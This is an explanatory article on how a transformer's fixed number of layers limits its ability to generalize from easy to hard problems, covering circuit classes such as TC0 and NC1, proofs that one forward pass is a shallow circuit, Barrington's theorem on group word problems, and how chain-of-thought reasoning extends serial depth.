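# How computational depth limits transfer from easy problems to hard ones, and what reasoning steps change

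## Difficulty as a number of steps, and how a transformer computes

Easy-to-hard transfer means solving hard problems after training only on easier ones. A language model's ability to do this depends partly on how it computes. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers each time they produce a piece of text. Many problems need a longer chain of operations as they get harder, but the number of layers stays the same. A model that answers in a single pass through its layers can therefore fit every easy instance and still be unable to solve the hard ones. Writing out intermediate reasoning steps and reading them back lets the model carry out a longer chain of operations.

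### Why people train on easy problems

Researchers study easy-to-hard transfer because trustworthy answers to hard problems are scarce. Specialists are expensive and make mistakes. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), people who have or are studying for a physics PhD can get as many as 40 percent of sufficiently narrow questions wrong, even when the answer is objective. Training data for school problems has neither drawback. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) simulates the scarcity using competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. It provides worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, which stand in for problems that people cannot label.

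The shortage is worst where nobody can check the answer at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses AI agents that do research on making AI systems safe. One could train such an agent on a task that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill transfers to a task that people judge badly, such as designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if nobody can grade the second task, nobody can measure the transfer directly either. The paper suggests, as one remedy, a theory good enough to predict transfer in advance. A limit on what a model can compute is a modest part of such a theory, since it holds whether or not anyone can grade the output.

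### Difficulty as dependent steps

"Hard" has several meanings that do not agree well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) includes an experiment on chess puzzles that measures difficulty by each puzzle's Elo rating, which reflects how well human players do on it. Models trained only on low-rated puzzles did well on those and underperformed on high-rated ones. However, a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa.

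In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the right and wrong answers of thousands of language models on six datasets to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, as examination boards do with pupils. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with this difficulty at 0.49 on a set of grade-school word problems and at −0.08 on a set of competition problems. Training on questions of one difficulty helped most on questions of similar difficulty, and sometimes made a model worse on questions of very different difficulty. These results are discouraging for easy-to-hard transfer in general, but they are weak evidence about computational depth, because a model can fail a benchmark question through missing knowledge or odd wording as easily as through the length of the solution.

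Instance size is closer to the kind of difficulty that matters for the argument about depth. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), each problem corresponds to a graph, and its complexity is the number of nodes plus the number of edges. Training on problems of complexity 14 or lower also raised accuracy on larger ones, with every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning. But a larger problem may only contain more independent pieces, which a machine can process in parallel. For the argument about depth, a harder problem has to be one that needs more steps that each depend on the result of the previous step.

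Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E. Someone makes *n* swaps, each time exchanging the cups in two positions, and the problem is to work out where each cup ends up. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E, and then swapping positions 2 and 3 gives B C A D E. The same two swaps in the opposite order give C A B D E, so the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the cups. Only the number of swaps changes as *n* grows. Tracking a hundred swaps requires no more knowledge than tracking three, and the row is always in one of the same 120 possible orders. Mathematicians call the set of these 120 rearrangements the group S5, and finding the net effect of a sequence of them is the group's word problem.

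Counting the steps of the obvious procedure can overstate a problem's difficulty. A person tracking whether a single cup ends upside down after *n* turns takes *n* steps, but the answer depends only on whether *n* is odd or even. A better measure is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. Even with the five cups, this chain can be shorter than the number of swaps, because two consecutive swaps can be combined into one rearrangement without knowing how the row stood before. A team of helpers could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 8 swaps in three rounds or 1,024 in ten. For *n* swaps, the chain then grows with the logarithm of *n* instead of with *n*. Whether a cleverer method could stop it growing altogether is an open question.

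### What happens in one forward pass

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the cup example, suppose each swap is one token. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and sends these vectors through its layers.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. In attention, the layer computes a score at every position for that position and each earlier one by multiplying two vectors. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of information from those positions. The feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results of both parts to the vector it started from. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. A forward pass is one run through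 all the layers, which produces one token.

A transformer computes a vector *h*(*i*, *l*) for each position *i* after each layer *l*, and *h*(*i*, *l*+1) depends only on *h*(1, *l*), …, *h*(*i*, *l*). No position has to wait for another in the same layer, so transformers run fast on parallel hardware. A longer input therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most *L* steps within a pass through a model with *L* layers. A 60-layer model applies 60 layers whether a problem has three swaps or three thousand. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only part of the network for each input, and sparse attention save computation but add no depth.

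Information therefore moves only upward through the layers. A result computed in layer 40 is available to layer 41, at the same position or a later one, but no vector carries it back to layer 3. The model can bring it back to the lower layers only by writing a token, which is added to the input and enters at the bottom on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to go through the written text at some point.

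Chain of thought uses this route by having the model write intermediate tokens and read them back before it answers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a process in which the model takes *n* input tokens and produces token *n*+1, then takes all *n*+1 tokens and produces token *n*+2, and so on for *T* steps.

With the cups, a model that answers at once must go from the list of swaps to the final order in a single pass. A model with a chain of thought can write B A C D E after the first swap, B C A D E after the second, and so on until the last line, which is the answer. Each new line requires only the previous line and the next swap, and applying the swap takes the same amount of work at the hundredth line as at the first. According to Li and colleagues, the number of layers limits the serial computation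 of a model without a chain of thought, while writing *T* intermediate tokens raises the limit to about *T*, which can grow with the problem.

### Circuits and the classes AC0, TC0, NC1 and P

Researchers compare the transformer with a circuit, a network of simple gates without loops, to determine precisely what a fixed number of layers can do. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes a bit from the bits it receives, and one gate gives the output. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so depth counts the operations that must happen one after another. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that the comparison fits because a layer is a parallel stage of computation and a transformer is a fixed stack of such stages. The detailed argument that one forward pass amounts to a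 shallow circuit requires assumptions about numerical precision.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length *n* requires a family of circuits, one for each *n*. Circuit families are compared by how their size and depth grow with *n*. Depth also depends on how many inputs each gate may take. One AND gate with 1,024 inputs can check that 1,024 bits are all 1, while two-input AND gates need a tree ten levels deep.

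The circuit classes all limit circuits to polynomial size, meaning at most *n* to some fixed power. Without this limit, depth would be a poor measure of difficulty, because a very shallow circuit could list every input for which the output is 1. Such a list is far too large to fit within the limit, because with ten possible pairs of cups to swap at each step, there are 10 to the power *n* sequences.

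In the table below, each of the four classes contains the ones above it. The examples come from *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), except the last, which Li and colleagues use in their experiments.

| Class | What it allows | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to AND and OR | Checking that brackets match, when they nest at most a fixed number of levels deep |
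| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Parity: deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, as with the single cup turned over *n* times |
| NC1 | Polynomial size, gates with at most two inputs, depth that grows with the logarithm of *n* | The five cups |
| P | Any method that an ordinary sequential computer can finish in polynomial time | Working out the output of an arbitrary circuit from its wiring and its inputs |

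Majority gates matter because they let a circuit count. Sorting a list and multiplying two whole numbers are also in TC0, so constant depth is less limiting than it sounds. The cup problem is in NC1 because the team of helpers can work in pairs. More generally, *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes that NC1 contains every regular language, which is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. A machine with 120 states can follow the cups.

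TC0 is provably larger than AC0, because it contains parity and majority, which both lie outside AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved the parity result in 1984. TC0 lies inside NC1, and NC1 inside P, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) notes that nobody knows whether either inclusion is strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta observe that even whether TC0 equals P is open. If it did, constant depth would suffice for everything a sequential computer can do in polynomial time, though hardly anyone expects this. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation between constant and logarithmic depth as widely believed and as a fundamental open problem.

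David Barrington proved that following the cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could do it, TC0 would contain all of NC1. The claim that constant-depth circuits with majority gates cannot follow the cups at every length is therefore equivalent to the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. For constant-depth circuits without majority gates (AC0), the same claim has been proved.

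All of these statements describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, so they do not give a number of swaps at which a particular model must fail. With a fixed maximum length, the problem has finitely many instances and the differences between the classes disappear. Strobl and colleagues defend treating length as unbounded, arguing that the maximum input length of real models keeps growing and that some of the predicted failures appear at modest lengths.

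### Expressible, learnable and length-generalizing

A task is expressible if some setting of the network's weights computes it. It is learnable if training finds such a setting from a feasible amount of data and computation. Length generalization is correct performance on instances longer than any in the training data. Circuit classes directly limit only what is expressible. If no setting of the weights solves the cups at a given length in one pass, no training method can produce one, and training on shorter lengths cannot transfer to that length. If such a setting does exist, training may still fail to find it, and a network that has learned to solve shorter lengths may still fail at longer ones.

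He and colleagues give an example of a task whose solution a transformer can express but training did not find. The task involves four cups, which can be rearranged only in ways that amount to an even number of swaps, and a dial with five positions. The cups have 12 arrangements and the dial has 5 settings, which makes 60 states, and the group is called A4×Z5. Shallow circuits can solve its word problem, which is to find the result of a sequence of moves, perfectly at any length. But small transformers trained to answer without a chain of thought reached only 1/4 accuracy on sequences of 128 elements. A model would get the same score by computing only the part of the answer that does not depend on the order of the moves, which narrows the 60 states to 4, and guessing among those.

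A model that succeeds on its training sequences may also fail on longer ones. Three swaps of the five cups make only 1,000 possible sequences, few enough for a network to memorize, and a memorized table would give the same answers on them as a general procedure. Even a procedure learned with a chain of thought may fail on much longer sequences. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn by gradient descent, the standard training method, to track a state through a sequence of changes while writing down each intermediate state. When exactly one change leads from any given state to any other, as with a dial, training on short sequences carried over to much longer ones. When many changes have the same effect on the state, it carried over only to lengths within a constant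 factor of those in training. Tracking a single cup through rearrangements of all five is an example of the second case, because 24 of the 120 rearrangements take a cup from the first position to the third.

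## Why one forward pass is a shallow circuit

A transformer multiplies, adds and divides numbers, while the gates of a circuit handle single bits. Showing that a forward pass is a constant-depth circuit therefore requires replacing every arithmetic operation with a subcircuit whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the input. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) does this for transformers that store numbers in about log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens. It proves that such transformers, with a fixed number of layers, can compute only functions in TC0, whatever their weights.

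### The proof, operation by operation

The proof limits the vector at each position to *c* log *n* bits, where *c* is a constant and the logarithm is base 2. For *n* = 1,024 tokens and *c* = 2, the limit is 20 bits. That is enough to record a position in the input or point to a few others, but far too little to hold the whole input, so the network has to spread its work over many positions.

Most of the proof uses lookup tables. A function of 20 bits has about a million possible inputs, and a circuit can store the answer to each. It needs one AND gate per possible input, which outputs 1 for that input only, and one OR gate per output bit, which combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, this computes any function in depth 3. The table for a function of *c* log *n* bits has 2 to the power *c* log *n* rows, which equals *n* to the power *c*, so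 its size is polynomial. A table over the entire input would need at least 2 to the power *n* rows, which is more than polynomial. The proof therefore needs the assumption about precision to keep each function's input to *c* log *n* bits.

A lookup table can compute any operation on a fixed number of vectors. For instance, the attention score of two positions depends on 2*c* log *n* bits. Each of the *n*² pairs of positions gets its own copy of the table, and all the copies run in parallel.

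In each layer, attention needs two sums over all positions, one of the *n* scores and one of the *n* weighted vectors. The terms of each sum have about *n* log *n* bits altogether, too many for a lookup table, so the circuit needs majority gates. To count the 1s among *n* bits, it can test in parallel, for every *k* from 1 to *n*, whether at least *k* of the bits are 1. Each test takes one majority gate with some of its inputs fixed. Adding *n* whole numbers of *n* bits each takes a more elaborate circuit, but constant depth is known to be enough.

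Transformers usually compute with floating-point numbers, each of which has a mantissa *m* and an exponent *e* and equals *m* × 2^*e*. Merrill and Sabharwal multiply these numbers by the same power of 2 to make them all whole, then add them exactly and round only the total. Since the exponent has at most (*c*/2) log *n* bits, its magnitude is at most about *n*^(*c*/2), so the whole numbers have only polynomially many bits.

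The table below lists the operations in order. The letter *a* stands for the depth of the circuit that adds *n* numbers.

| Operation | Circuit | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Encode each token and its position (once) | Lookup table | 3 |
| Compute the attention scores | Lookup table | 3 |
| Add up the scores | Addition with majority gates | *a* |
| Divide each score by the total and multiply it by the vector | Lookup table | 3 |
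| Add up the weighted vectors | Addition with majority gates | *a* |
| Apply the feed-forward network and add the old vector | Lookup table | 3 |

One layer has depth 9 + 2*a*, and a transformer with *L* layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*L*, which is 543 + 120*a* for 60 layers. The depth does not depend on the input length *n*, which affects only the number of gates. That number grows polynomially with *n*.

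The proof does not depend on how the network computes its scores or what its feed-forward part does, because a lookup table can store any function. Redesigning these parts therefore does not avoid the limit as long as the number of layers and the precision stay within the assumptions. Yuan and colleagues report that transformers with rotary position encodings, a common way to represent each token's position, also stay within TC0.

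Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a stronger version, in which a single program with only about log *n* bits of memory can write out the right circuit for every *n*. Without this condition, the circuits for different input lengths could be unrelated and have answers wired in that no algorithm could compute. Adding the condition allows a direct comparison between transformers and ordinary algorithms. The stronger version requires that the score and the feed-forward map also be computable with about log *n* bits of memory, which is true of ordinary arithmetic on numbers this short.

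This upper bound is close to exact. Li and colleagues consider transformers whose vector length can grow polynomially with *n* and whose weights can differ for each input length. With a fixed number of layers and log *n* bits per number, these transformers compute exactly the functions in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2*d* layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth *d* if the input includes a description of the circuit.

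### What changes with precision and attention

Computers round after every addition, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal round once at the end of each sum. Li and colleagues object that this matters because repeated rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions, and the constant-depth circuit for adding whole numbers works only if the order makes no difference. They recover the TC0 bound with rounding at every step for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, with log *n* bits. It is not known whether the bound also holds for floating-point numbers with log *n* bits in the mantissa, even if the exponent has only a fixed number of bits.

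With a fixed number of bits for both parts, the limit becomes stricter. Li and colleagues prove that one forward pass then lies in AC0, which does not contain parity. For example, a format that keeps three binary digits can represent 8 and 10 but not 9, so a running count that goes up by 1 stops at 8, because 8 + 1 rounds back to 8. Rounded addition also can't track whether the count is odd without storing the count itself. That would require exchanging two states whenever the machine reads a 1, but if one total is at least as large as another, it remains so after adding the same number to both and rounding. Li and colleagues use this property to show that AC0 circuits can compute the sums. Their proof covers numbers added one after another in a fixed order. They leave open the case of adding them in a tree, which is common on parallel hardware.

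The form of attention matters as much as the precision. In unique hard attention, each position reads only from the position with the highest score, or the leftmost one if several tie. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* that these transformers stay in AC0, even when their vectors can hold arbitrary values and their layers can apply arbitrary functions. No layer adds up *n* terms, because the new vector at a position depends only on the old one and on one other vector for each attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel). With a fixed number of heads and layers, only polynomially many different vectors can occur, so a circuit can represent each one by a label of about log *n* bits and compute on the labels with lookup tables. It can find the highest score using only comparisons between pairs.

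If attention averages over tied positions instead, it can compute majority, which is outside AC0. A head that gives every position the same score returns the fraction of 1s in the input, and the feed-forward network compares this fraction with one half. The softmax attention in real language models also averages. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a four-layer transformer with softmax attention that computes parity. A transformer with unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers cannot do this. A proof about hard attention is therefore poor evidence about what language models can express.

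*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a computer program can. This does not contradict the TC0 bound, because the proof uses a transformer with unlimited precision and many passes. It stores rational numbers with as many digits as the computation requires, which no real machine does. With unlimited digits, a single vector could hold the entire input, and the lookup tables in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof would become too large. Pérez and colleagues' transformer also feeds its output vectors back in for as many steps as it needs, instead of using a single pass.

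### Sixteen-bit numbers, context windows and longer inputs

Real models usually store numbers in 16 or 32 bits, however long the input is. This is a tighter restriction than log *n* bits once *n* is large, so the upper bound still applies. The difficulty is how large *n* has to be. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, so a lookup table for it would have 2 to the power 65,536 rows. That number is a constant, but it is far larger than the length of any input a model will ever process. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that their results do not rule out practical transformers solving difficult problems when inputs are relatively short.

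The objection applies more to the table than to the claim about depth. Li and colleagues' bounds allow vectors that grow with the input, so the bounds do not need a table for a whole vector. A circuit can multiply pairs of 16-bit numbers, using only the 32 bits in each pair, and then add the products. Chips do this with far fewer gates than a table would need. A result has to pass through the same number of layers either way.

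A transformer has a fixed context window, the maximum number of tokens it accepts. For any single input length *n*, a large enough circuit can store the right answer to every input in a lookup table. He et al. therefore limit both the depth and the size of the circuit. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy of any circuit with depth at most *d* and at most *n* to the power *s* gates, where *d* and *s* stay constant as *n* grows. A particular transformer corresponds to particular values of *d* and *s*, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for those values.

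The theory doesn't specify a length at which accuracy must fall, but in experiments with small models it fell on short sequences. He and colleagues trained transformers without a chain of thought on the word problem of A5, the group of the 60 rearrangements of five items that can be made with an even number of swaps. Accuracy collapsed on sequences of 16 elements with two layers and 64 elements with four. These sequences are far shorter than a modern language model's context window, but the networks were also very small.

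Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using the bound as a quick test of conjectures in complexity theory. One could train a transformer on a problem thought to be outside TC0. If it then perfectly solved harder instances than any in its training data, this would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. The hint would be weak, because the transformer could succeed at every length tested and still fail at a longer one.

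A longer input makes a transformer's computation wider but not deeper. Ten times as many tokens make a hundred times as many pairs of positions, and each layer computes an attention score for about half of those pairs. The definition of TC0 allows for this growth, since it lets the number of gates increase polynomially with input length.

In the example where helpers combine cup swaps in pairs, a longer input adds helpers, because each extra token adds a position that can do some of the combining. A longer input also requires more rounds, which the layers have to provide.

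Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and conjecture that any architecture that is equally easy to run in parallel has similar limits. They also mention that the restriction could help training by narrowing the range of functions it has to search, but they have no evidence for this.

### Running the model a fixed number of times

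Most uses of a language model involve more than one pass, since even a short answer usually has several tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. He et al. extend it to constant-pass pipelines, their term for procedures with a fixed number of stages. Each stage receives the original input and the results of earlier stages, and either runs the model once or applies some other shallow computation. For example, a program might get a one-word answer from the model, have the model check it, and then have it answer again. He et al. prove that every such pipeline is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the task's ceiling either.

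The proof shows that every stage of the pipeline has constant depth. A stage first assembles the model's input text by copying symbols to positions fixed in advance. It then runs the forward pass, whose circuit has constant depth. Finally, it samples a token by adding up the model's probabilities in order and taking the first token at which the running total exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. A TC0 circuit can compute all the running totals and comparisons in parallel. The depth of the pipeline is the sum of the depths of its stages.

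A 60-layer model that writes a five-token answer thus applies 300 layers in sequence. The longer stack may solve instances of a given length that a single pass cannot, but 300 is still a constant that doesn't grow with the input. The argument also holds if a stage passes on a vector instead of a token, because it doesn't depend on the intermediate result being text.

The number of passes can even grow slightly with the input length without taking the model out of TC0. Suppose a model writes *T* tokens before it answers, each of them a 0 or a 1, and always chooses the more probable one. Li and colleagues point out that a circuit can contain a separate branch for each of the 2 to the power *T* possible texts. The whole text is fixed within a branch, so the circuit can check all the tokens at once, testing whether the model would write each token after the ones before it. Only one branch passes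 all its checks, and the circuit outputs the model's answer from that branch. For an input of *n* tokens, if *T* is log *n*, there are only *n* branches. A larger vocabulary raises the number of branches, but the number remains polynomial in *n*. If *T* equals *n*, there are 2 to the power *n* branches, and the circuit is too large. The written text therefore has to grow faster than log *n* before it can take the model beyond TC0.

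## Tasks that need more depth as they get harder

One forward pass stays within TC0, so the depth limit matters only for tasks outside TC0. Word problems of groups are the most useful candidates because the group's structure determines whether longer sequences need more depth.

### The word problem of a group

A group is a set of moves in which making any two moves in a row has the same effect as a single move in the set. The set also includes the identity, which changes nothing, and an inverse for each move, which undoes it. For example, the turns of a dial with five positions form the group Z5, and the rearrangements of five cups form the group S5.

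The word problem is to find the single move that a sequence *g*1, *g*2, …, *gn* amounts to. Huang and colleagues use a yes-or-no version, which is to decide whether the sequence amounts to the identity, the move that leaves every cup where it started. The two versions need nearly the same depth, because a circuit can use the yes-or-no version to find the full answer. For five cups, it adds the inverse of each of the 120 possible moves to the end of its own copy of the sequence and checks in parallel which copy amounts to the identity.

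In the cup problem, each token is a swap of two cups, while a token in the word problem of S5 can be any of the 120 rearrangements of five cups. This makes little difference because any rearrangement takes at most four swaps, so a sequence of *n* rearrangements can be written as at most 4*n* swaps.

### Barrington's theorem

Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that following five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1 by turning a circuit of two-input gates into a list of instructions for moving cups. Each instruction specifies one input bit, a rearrangement to apply if the bit is 1, and another if it is 0. Once the input is fixed, the list becomes a sequence of rearrangements, and the final order of the cups gives the circuit's output.

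The main step is to compute AND by moving five cups. Move *a* shifts each cup one position to the right, with the last cup going to the front. Move *b* takes the cups in positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to positions 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. Both moves are 5-cycles, meaning that repeating either one takes each cup through all five positions before it returns to where it started. The program for *x* AND *y* has four instructions, and an instruction does nothing if its bit is 0.

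| Instruction | *x* = 1, *y* = 1 | *x* = 1, *y* = 0 | *x* = 0, *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| If *x* is 1, apply *a* | E A B C D | E A B C D | A B C D E |
| If *y* is 1, apply *b* | A C E D B | E A B C D | B D A E C |
| If *x* is 1, undo *a* | C E D B A | A B C D E | B D A E C |
| If *y* is 1, undo *b* | D C A E B | A B C D E | A B C D E |

If only one bit is 1, the program makes one move and then undoes it, so the cups return to their original order. If both are 1, the program does *a*, *b*, undo *a*, undo *b*, which leaves the cups in a new order. Mathematicians call this sequence the commutator of *a* and *b*. It computes AND because the order changes exactly when both bits are 1.

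This commutator is itself a 5-cycle, so the program can serve as part of a larger one. The larger program uses the programs for two smaller circuits in place of the bits *x* and *y*. It may need a different 5-cycle from each, but renumbering the positions throughout a program turns its 5-cycle into any other without adding instructions. NOT adds no instructions either, because it only requires changing the last instruction to also undo the program's 5-cycle. The row then returns to its starting order when the circuit outputs 1 and changes when it outputs 0. An OR gate is an AND gate with NOT applied to both inputs and the output.

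The program for an AND gate runs the program for each of its two inputs twice, so each level of gates multiplies the length by at most four. A circuit of depth *d* therefore needs at most 4^*d* instructions, or 1,048,576 for depth 10. If the depth is *c* log *n*, the length is at most 4^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^(2*c*), which is polynomial in *n*.

A constant-depth circuit that could track five cups could also run any such list. It would only have to look up each instruction's rearrangement, which depends on a single bit, and then track the cups through those rearrangements in order.

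The theorem surprised people because five cups are such a small memory. In 1983, Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul had conjectured that a program with a fixed number of internal states could not compute majority in polynomial length, since it seems to have nowhere to keep a count. Barrington compares such a program to a chimpanzee that knows a few symbols, cannot count, and sees one square of a tape at a time. His theorem implies that the chimpanzee could still find out whether most of the squares are black by following a list of instructions of polynomial length.

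### Why five cups are harder than four

The commutator trick fails for a dial, because turning it by *a*, turning it by *b* and then undoing both always returns it to its starting position. A dial's word problem is also easy to solve directly, by adding up all the turns and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of positions.

With four cups the order of the moves matters, but the trick still fails at a third level of AND, which would never change the row. The commutators of the 24 rearrangements all lie among the 12 that an even number of swaps can produce. The commutators of those 12 lie in a set of 4, and the commutators of those 4 are all the identity. Groups in which repeatedly taking commutators ends with only the identity are called solvable. With five cups this never happens, because the commutators generate A5, the 60 even rearrangements, and the commutators of A5 generate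 all of A5 again.

Barrington also showed that the problem is easy for solvable groups by giving a method that uses only counting. The failure of one trick would not have proved this. With three cups, for example, every rearrangement is either a rotation of the row by 0, 1 or 2 places, or a swap of the first two cups followed by such a rotation. A swap reverses the direction in which a rotation counts. For each move, the method counts the swaps up to and including that move. It then adds up the rotations, counting a rotation backwards if its number of swaps is odd, and takes the remainder after dividing by 3. The final order of the cups depends only on this remainder and on whether the total number of swaps is odd or even.

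A circuit can do the counting for all moves in parallel, so it takes two rounds whether there are three moves or three million. The same method takes four rounds for four cups. Because majority gates can count, the word problem of every solvable group is in TC0.

Barrington extended the commutator trick to every finite group that is not solvable, showing that the word problem for each is as hard as any problem in NC1. The number of states in a group therefore does not reliably predict how hard its word problem is. A dial with 60 positions has as many states as the group A5, but only A5 has a word problem this hard, and even a dial with a million positions has an easier word problem than five cups.

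The problem becomes even harder if the number of cups grows with the number of moves. *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1* (2013) studies the problem of deciding whether *t* even rearrangements of *t* cups together swap the first cup with the second and the third with the fourth. Circuits of two-input gates with depth proportional to log *t* can decide this for all large *t* only if NC1 equals L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with about log *n* bits of memory on inputs of length *n*. Combining moves in pairs still takes only log *t* rounds, but each round now needs a depth of about log *t*, because two-input gates need that much depth to look up one of *t* positions.

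### Formulas, graphs, circuits and arithmetic

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false values with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(*x* AND *y*) OR NOT *z*". Evaluating one is as hard as following the cups. A circuit of two-input gates with depth *c* log *n* becomes a formula with at most *n*^*c* inputs if each gate is copied every time its output is used. A constant-depth circuit for evaluating formulas would therefore solve every problem in NC1. He and colleagues list formula evaluation itself among the problems in NC1. This includes formulas whose brackets nest *n* levels deep, so evaluating a formula can take far fewer serial steps than it has levels of nesting.

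In graph connectivity, the task is to decide from a list of nodes and links whether a path leads from one given node to another. Following a cup is a special case. The graph has five nodes for the positions before the first move and five more for the positions after each move, and each position is linked to the one where the next move takes its cup. A cup that starts in position 1 ends in position 3 exactly when a path leads from position 1 in the first set of nodes to position 3 in the last. If TC0 differs from NC1, constant depth is therefore not enough for connectivity either.

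A circuit of depth proportional to log *n* can decide whether two of *n* nodes are connected, if its gates can take any number of inputs. A standard method is to look for the midpoint of a path. Once the circuit has computed which pairs of nodes are at most 8 links apart, it can find the pairs at most 16 apart by checking every possible midpoint in parallel. Each round doubles the distance, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 nodes. UMass' *Lecture 17*, a set of course slides on complexity theory, adapts this method to programs with few states.

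Circuit evaluation means computing a circuit's output on given inputs. It differs from formula evaluation because a gate can send its output to many other gates. Writing the circuit out as a formula may double its size at every level, and no known general method does much better than working through the gates in order. Every problem in P reduces to circuit evaluation, so constant depth would be enough only if TC0 equalled P. Li and colleagues mention iterated squaring, another task that researchers conjecture to be inherently serial. It involves repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number.

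Sorting, multiplication and division are all in TC0, although people find them laborious. To sort a list, a circuit can compare every pair of items at once and count how many items are smaller than each one, which gives that item's place in the sorted list. To multiply two numbers, a circuit can form all the rows of a schoolbook multiplication in parallel and then add them, and adding *n* numbers takes constant depth. Division needs a more complicated circuit, but its depth is also constant.

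| Task | Depth known to be enough | Could constant depth be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, multiplication, division | Constant | Yes |
| Following a dial or four cups | Constant | Yes |
| Following five cups | Proportional to log *n* | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Evaluating a Boolean formula | Proportional to log *n* | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Graph connectivity | Proportional to log *n*, with any number of inputs per gate | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
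| Evaluating a circuit | Roughly the number of levels in the circuit | Only if TC0 = P |

A task can require a lot of work but little depth. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes 10,000 single-digit products, far more work than following twenty swaps of five cups, which takes perhaps a minute. A person has to compute the products one at a time, but a circuit can compute them together because none depends on another. A circuit also needs no more depth for a sequence of a thousand turns of a dial than for a sequence of ten.

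Longer multiplications are therefore a poor test of whether a lack of depth prevents easy-to-hard transfer. Language models make mistakes on them, but multiplication is in TC0, so a fixed depth is enough for any length and the circuit classes cannot explain those mistakes. A particular model may still have too few layers for the constant-depth method.

### How often a shallow circuit must fail

Even when a task lies outside TC0, the inputs that a shallow circuit gets wrong could be so rare that no test would include one. He and colleagues therefore classify tasks by their ceiling, the best accuracy that a circuit of fixed depth *d* and size *n*^*s* can reach. Accuracy is an average over inputs, so the ceiling depends on how often each input occurs as well as on the rule that determines the correct answer.

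They distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits is right on every input.
- It is average-case serial if shallow circuits must fail on a constant fraction of inputs. For some fixed ε above zero, the ceiling is at most 1 − ε at every sufficiently large *n*, whatever the values of *d* and *s*.
- It is maximally serial if shallow circuits do essentially no better than guessing. For every *k*, the ceiling exceeds the accuracy of guessing by at most 1/*n*^*k* once *n* is large enough.

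The word problem of A5 can be inherently serial without being average-case serial. Suppose that sequences with more than three moves other than the identity have a total probability of at most 2^(−*n*). A shallow circuit can solve all the other sequences by counting to find the moves that aren't the identity and looking up their product. Its accuracy is then at least 1 − 2^(−*n*), even though no shallow circuit solves every sequence if the conjecture is true. A proof that a task lies outside TC0 therefore doesn't imply that a model's average accuracy will fall.

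Finding the final arrangement after a sequence of rearrangements in S5 is average-case serial if every sequence is equally likely. A shallow circuit can tell whether the final arrangement is even or odd by counting the odd rearrangements. This narrows the 120 possible arrangements to 60, so a guess is right with probability 1/60, twice the rate of blind guessing. Assuming a conjecture about TC0, He and colleagues prove that shallow circuits can't exceed this accuracy by more than a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/*n*.

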